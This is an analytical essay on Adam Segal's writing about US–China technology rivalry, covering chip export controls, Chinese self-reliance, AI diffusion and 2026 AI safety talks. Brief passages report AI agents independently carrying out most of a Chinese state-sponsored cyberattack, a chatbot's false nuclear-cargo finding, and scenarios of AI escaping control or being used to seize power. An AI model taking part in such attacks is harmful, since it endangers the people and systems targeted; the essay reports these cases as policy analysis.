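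Self-reliance did not require full independence, which Segal considered unrealistic for any country. He thought Xi wanted to reduce China's exposure to foreign pressure while keeping foreigners dependent on China. He saw both aims in "dual circulation", a loosely defined strategy of building up the domestic market and making the economy more resilient. Xi had described the world's reliance on Chinese supply chains as a deterrent to anyone who might cut China off.

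The essay also contains another possible explanation for the companies' change of heart. In 2021 Beijing was fining its largest internet platforms, investigating the ride-hailing company DiDi and telling technology companies to focus less on selling cabbages and more on science. Segal noted that investors were moving into chips partly to escape this scrutiny, and venture capital for Chinese chip companies reached a record $8.9 billion in the second quarter. A company such as Alibaba, which designed its own chips, might have been trying to protect itself from Washington or to placate Beijing. Huawei's motive is clearer because it had lost its suppliers. It had also fallen from first to ninth in world smartphone sales in sixteen months.

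### What Chinese officials wrote and what companies bought

In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) tested whether American actions changed Chinese policy. The four authors included Henry Farrell, who had reviewed *The Hacked World Order*. They tracked terms in about half a million articles on science and technology from more than 650 Chinese newspapers, published between 2005 and 2021, and checked the results against party and government documents. They propose that agencies within a large state disagree about the risks of foreign technology. A "knowledge shock", an unexpected event that reveals something new about those risks, gives leaders a focal point for bringing the agencies together.

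Language about decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two countries' technology systems, first rose in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban. It spiked again in May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on its list of restricted companies. Before 2018, only security publications had shown much concern about the subject, and only sporadically. Afterwards that concern spread to general, economic and scientific newspapers, while mentions of "international cooperation" leveled off and fell. References to "chokepoints" and to a "whole-of-nation system" for innovation also became more common in policy documents.

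This is good evidence for the part of Segal's argument that concerns the state. It also qualifies Feigenbaum's account of a belief handed down since the Korean War, because old beliefs alone do not explain a jump in a particular month. But party-controlled newspapers mostly show what officials wanted one another to think. They cannot show whether Alibaba's engineers preferred a Chinese chip. The data also end in 2021, before the most sweeping controls.

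The evidence is thinner for the period after October 2022. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"* predicted that the controls introduced that month would be an even bigger "Sputnik moment" for China than the earlier measures against Huawei. Tan and colleagues note that Beijing created a central party commission on science and technology in spring 2023, and that the government justified the reorganization partly by citing "external containment and suppression". No known statement by Segal addresses the October 2022 controls or any later chip rules. His essays were about milder measures, so they don't establish his view of the later ones.

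The best evidence that Chinese companies had not really come to share the state's aim of self-reliance is their demand for American chips when Washington relaxed the rules. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip that the Biden rules had kept out. A rule the next month introduced case-by-case review of applications, which had previously been presumed denied. According to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), sellers asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China in six months. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

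Few H200s reached China, partly because of Beijing's own restrictions. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been very few shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China was licensing imports of the chips case by case, and that most of the buyers' allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

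The state now requires companies to follow a policy that Segal expected them to choose. Export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to keep a domestic supplier in reserve, but many would still buy Nvidia's chips if both governments let them. His explanation best fits companies that had no choice, such as Huawei after 2019.

Progress in chip production is harder to judge. James reported that domestic products had cornered China's market for AI chips, but that market is protected and is only a small part of the one covered by the 70 percent target. Dominating it does not show that Chinese chips are as good as foreign ones or that there are enough of them. A chip designed in China may also be made in a foreign factory. In November 2026, American officials were still writing rules to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

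### Buying time or spending leverage

Chris McGuire, a former American official who is now a CFR fellow, disagrees with Segal's 2019 view on whether the United States can slow China down. He called export controls the only American tool that can slow China's AI development in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. Training and running AI models takes enormous computing power, and China cannot yet make enough good chips to supply it. McGuire credited the controls with helping American companies to a seven-month lead, and warned that H200 chip sales could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. In his own entry in the collection, Segal mentioned export controls only in passing and took no position on them.

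A seven-month lead is hard to attribute to one cause. McGuire noted that American cloud companies would spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which would have put them ahead of most rivals under any export rules. His H200 forecast has not come true yet, because few chips were delivered. But the large number of applications supports his main premise. Chinese companies would hardly have wanted millions of American chips if domestic ones were good and plentiful, so withholding them must do China some harm.

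Leaks are a larger problem for his case. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a license and had Alibaba as its main customer. Senators asked Huang, then the head of Nvidia, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. Until investigators find out, nobody can say how much computing power the controls have denied to China. McGuire concludes that the rules need better enforcement, and the administration has moved in that direction. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that on November 16, 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi, the administration issued a rule aimed at the overseas data centers where Chinese companies train their models.

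The rule requires licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies can avoid the new requirement by reporting what they do. It also limits renting by requiring a license for a data center serving a Chinese company above a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H200s, according to Park (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24. The rule formally repealed Biden's plan for rationing AI chips around the world, which had never taken effect.

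The main reply to McGuire is that export controls weaken the leverage they depend on. Washington can cut China off only while China, and the countries that supply it, rely on American technology. Segal pointed out in 2021 that Beijing had given itself legal powers to punish foreign companies for obeying American sanctions. A Korean or Dutch manufacturer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might find it simplest to remove American technology from its products, and Washington would then lose influence over its sales everywhere.

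How much weight this deserves depends on timing. McGuire believes AI may be entering a period of very rapid progress, and if he is right, a delay now could justify losing a good deal of influence in the 2030s. Segal was writing about a contest without an obvious end, in which it made sense to keep some leverage in reserve. The findings of Tan and colleagues support McGuire. If Chinese policy had already turned in 2018, the controls of 2022 gave Beijing less new motivation than the reply assumes, and relaxing them now would not restore its trust. The H200 episode also supports his case, since Beijing kept most of the chips out when Washington offered them.

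The argument about leverage is stronger for the machines that make chips. China needed foreign equipment when Segal wrote in 2021, and it still does. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would ban all exports to China of the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A ban would do more damage than withholding finished chips, and would give Chinese chipmakers their strongest reason yet to develop a replacement. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least eighteen months. McGuire expects Congress to pass both by the end of 2026.

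## Artificial intelligence in the rivalry with China, 2019–2026

Export controls can at best give the United States time, and Segal has written more about how to use that time. In September 2019 a CFR task force published *Innovation and National Security: Keeping Our Edge*. Segal directed the project and was one of the task force's twenty members. CFR's announcement, *Absent a New National Strategy, the U.S. Risks Losing Its Edge* (2019), quotes a line that seems to fit Segal's own views: "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

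Federal spending on research and development had fallen from 1.2 percent of GDP in 1985 to 0.66 percent in 2016. In the chapter *Restore Federal Funding for Research and Development*, the task force proposed raising it to 1.1 percent, or about $230 billion a year, and giving universities up to an additional $20 billion a year for five years. To attract talent, it wanted Congress to pay for up to 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and grant permanent residence to foreigners who earned advanced science degrees in the United States. The task force opposed broad bans on Chinese students because it thought they would hurt American research and help Beijing's propaganda.

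Under the proposal, ten to fifteen allied countries would coordinate their export controls and develop norms for AI. The task force cited satellites as an example of why export controls require allied cooperation. Washington had tightly restricted sales of space technology to China for three decades, but China still became a space power. Meanwhile, the American share of the commercial satellite industry fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent in 2018, though the controls may not have caused all of that decline.

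Most of this had already appeared in *Advantage*, with smaller sums. The task force thought China's ability to pool health, industrial and mobile data might give it an edge in AI, but chips turned out to be a tighter constraint than data. The task force also doubted that companies would pay for large, risky research. Yet American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for nondefense AI research the following year.

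In November 2024, Segal and Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist-in-residence, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration* that the market often rewards companies for releasing a product before they can show it is safe. They proposed an AI Commission, modeled on the agency that regulates car safety, that would inspect AI systems, investigate incidents, fine companies and order recalls. They also wanted more money for universities, partly so that people without a product to sell could judge the technology. Finally, they called for faster approval of the power projects that data centers need.

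The Trump administration instead began by revoking President Biden's executive order on AI safety. A company can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Elbaum and Segal do not discuss this problem with the recall idea, although most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### Four things to watch in China

Segal's "Keep a Close Eye on China's AI Efforts" appeared in the January 2026 collection by McGuire and colleagues. He writes that Americans invoke China in almost every argument about AI, from export controls to state regulation, and that the strength of those arguments depends on what is really happening there. China's AI efforts vary across provinces, industries and companies, as does the mix of state support and private initiative. He asks policymakers to watch four areas.

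Segal begins with innovation and with diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. He had explained why diffusion matters in a February 2025 podcast, *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that electricity changed war through its many uses in armies and factories, not through electric ray guns. By the same reasoning, a country with slightly weaker models could gain more from AI if its companies used them better.

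New Chinese AI models are fairly easy to judge because the companies that make them want publicity. Chipmakers' progress is harder to judge, because they may exaggerate it under pressure at home to show results, or understate it to avoid scrutiny from foreign governments trying to hold them back. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed about as well as the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire's interview in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models, a practice called distillation. Outsiders could test K3's abilities within weeks, but they depend largely on a rival government's account of how Moonshot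 built it.

No comparable test exists for diffusion. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls for AI throughout society, as Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* reports. In early 2026 Alibaba began letting people shop through its Qwen chatbot, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracker kept by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The plan and the product launch show what officials and companies intend, but not how many Chinese firms work differently because of AI.

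Diffusion also shaped Segal's view of the chip controls that began in October 2022, which he discussed directly in the podcast but not in his essays. He thought the controls were having an effect, because a country needs chips to use AI widely as well as to invent it. But he conceded that they were making China more innovative by pushing universities to work with companies. In 2019 he had said there was "no way" to slow China down.

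The next area is adoption by the military and security services. The People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its communications and decisions, and Segal notes that in 2025 Chinese operators used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in cyberattacks. According to his colleague Kat Duffy in the same collection, the American company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that agents had independently carried out 80 to 90 percent of one Chinese state-sponsored operation, faster than any human hackers could.

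The public knows about that operation because the hackers used Anthropic's model, which let the company watch them. If hackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have no record of what they did. Much of what outsiders know about American military AI also comes from a company. Anthropic argued publicly with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons while the military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A Chinese company would be unlikely to quarrel with the army in public, so foreigners may learn of Chinese military AI mainly when it is used against them.

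Segal's third concern is the position of private companies, which drive most Chinese AI development. The party needs them but also wants them to serve China's self-reliance, and its support can stifle them or waste money. Their role in supplying the military seems to be growing, though the older defense firms still dominate. Both sides of the companies' relationship with the party were visible in early 2026. The start-up Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, while The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) described an increasingly complex set of rules for companies like it.

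A few months later Segal sounded surer about this, writing in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for CFR, that there was "little question" the party was in command. He also counted the stability of the relationship among China's competitive advantages. In the H200 episode, Chinese companies badly wanted Nvidia chips, and Beijing let in far fewer than they sought. Beijing prevailed, which supports Segal's view that the party is in command, but the conflict suggests the relationship is less stable than he described.

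The last issue is adoption abroad. Washington talks of the world relying on an American "tech stack", the layers of chips, data centers, models and applications that make up an AI system. Segal expects companies to make most of the choices about which AI to use, and to care whether a model works with their payment, identity and privacy systems. Chinese open-weight models appeal to developing countries because they are often cheap and anyone can adapt them. But some governments, especially in Europe, want AI of their own.

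On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers use many companies' models, American models handled 76 percent of traffic in September 2025. A year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones, according to Wang Zhiyuan, writing on the Chinese site Huxiu. The count leaves out customers who buy directly from American companies and anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, so it could overstate or understate the Chinese share. A developer who picks a Chinese model may also still rely on American technology. The Chinese model K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire points out that almost all the specialized chips that can run it are American.

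Segal ends the essay by asking for "some humility about what we think we know is happening in China." The evidence is scattered across company announcements, provincial budgets, military journals and tests of models, and few people can assess all of it, so he wants AI specialists and China specialists to work together. His own record is another reason for humility, since in 2011 he expected China to need decades to catch up.

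### Whether there is a race

Segal told the podcast that he did not think "race" was a great phrase for the competition in AI, because a race to the moon has an end point and he did not expect AI to have one. In the January collection, Jessica Brandt, another CFR fellow, also objected to the term and suggested thinking of a decathlon instead. She argued that only the order of finish matters in a race, while the United States and China are competing in several fields at once and will go on doing so. She discussed three: building the best models, getting AI into national-security agencies, and shaping international rules. China's authoritarian system may help it in the second.

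Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which *Foreign Affairs* published on the same day as the CFR collection. American companies would lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Segal also calls the AI world bipolar. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, close to Kahl's figures of 70 and 10.

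McGuire's contribution to the collection gives the best reason for keeping the metaphor. He thought AI might be entering a "takeoff", in which models help build their successors and so speed up further progress. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, programming tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. Two years earlier, the limit was two minutes. If progress compounds this way, a small lead could grow until nobody could close it, which would give the AI race a finish line. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea spread among Biden officials after the release of ChatGPT.

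Michael Horowitz, also of CFR, thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and proposed "adoption" as the word of the year. He thought the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting with it. He also predicted that sales of American chips would help Chinese companies compete at the frontier, but too few H200s have arrived to show whether he was right.

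Progress in 2026 has so far supported McGuire's view of how fast AI would advance. He expected it to manage week-long projects by the end of the year, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the American lead over China has not grown the way a takeoff would suggest. McGuire put it at seven months in January and at six to eight months in July, after K3. He would reply that China kept up by using banned chips and distillation, and that the gap would have widened if Washington had stopped both. That may be true, but if rivals can keep shrinking a lead by copying, holding it hardly amounts to winning the race.

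Segal does not choose between these views. He writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, but that this "is not a given". If AI begins to improve itself, he expects that Europe, India and other middle powers will never catch up. He does not ask whether China would be left behind too, the question on which McGuire and Kahl disagree.

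### Accidents and the talks of autumn 2026

Segal writes much less about AI accidents than about rivalry. None of his four areas concerns AI systems that fail or escape human control, or how China would handle such an event. In *The AI Balance of Power* he worries that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power, but in that scenario people still control the machines. He discusses accidents most fully in his proposal with Elbaum, which is about regulating American products.

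Segal addressed the subject further in a survey of foreign policy experts that he ran with Brandt in the spring of 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that over 70 percent of respondents thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent. Respondents also thought that rushed decisions and loss of control over autonomous weapons would make war between great powers more likely. Most of the 362 responses came from North America, and only 3 percent of respondents who gave a location were in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides little evidence of what Chinese experts expect.

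In the survey summary *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that over 70 percent of respondents called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". This overstates the result, because the experts were judging what effect an accident would have if it happened, and a similar share expected the same effect from a binding treaty. Respondents saw a deal between Washington and Beijing as the most likely route to binding rules, which Brandt and Segal called "a dim prospect".

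The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). If they are right, the talks would also reduce the ignorance that worries Segal.

The case for talks grew more concrete in September. Wang recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst rejected that conclusion. The Pentagon declined to comment. Around the same time, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes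 to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that Xi's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement. But the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Wang, and the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

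This is much less than the binding agreement in the survey, so it does not prove Brandt and Segal wrong. It fits Singer's (2026) argument in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. It also resembles the direct talks that Segal has long recommended for cyberspace.

The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November in Shenzhen. The incident channel was further behind, and Wang wrote in late September that it was still only a concept. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States, but China had not clearly taken responsibility for its side of the channel. It also insisted on reciprocity so that Washington could not decide alone what counted as a serious incident.
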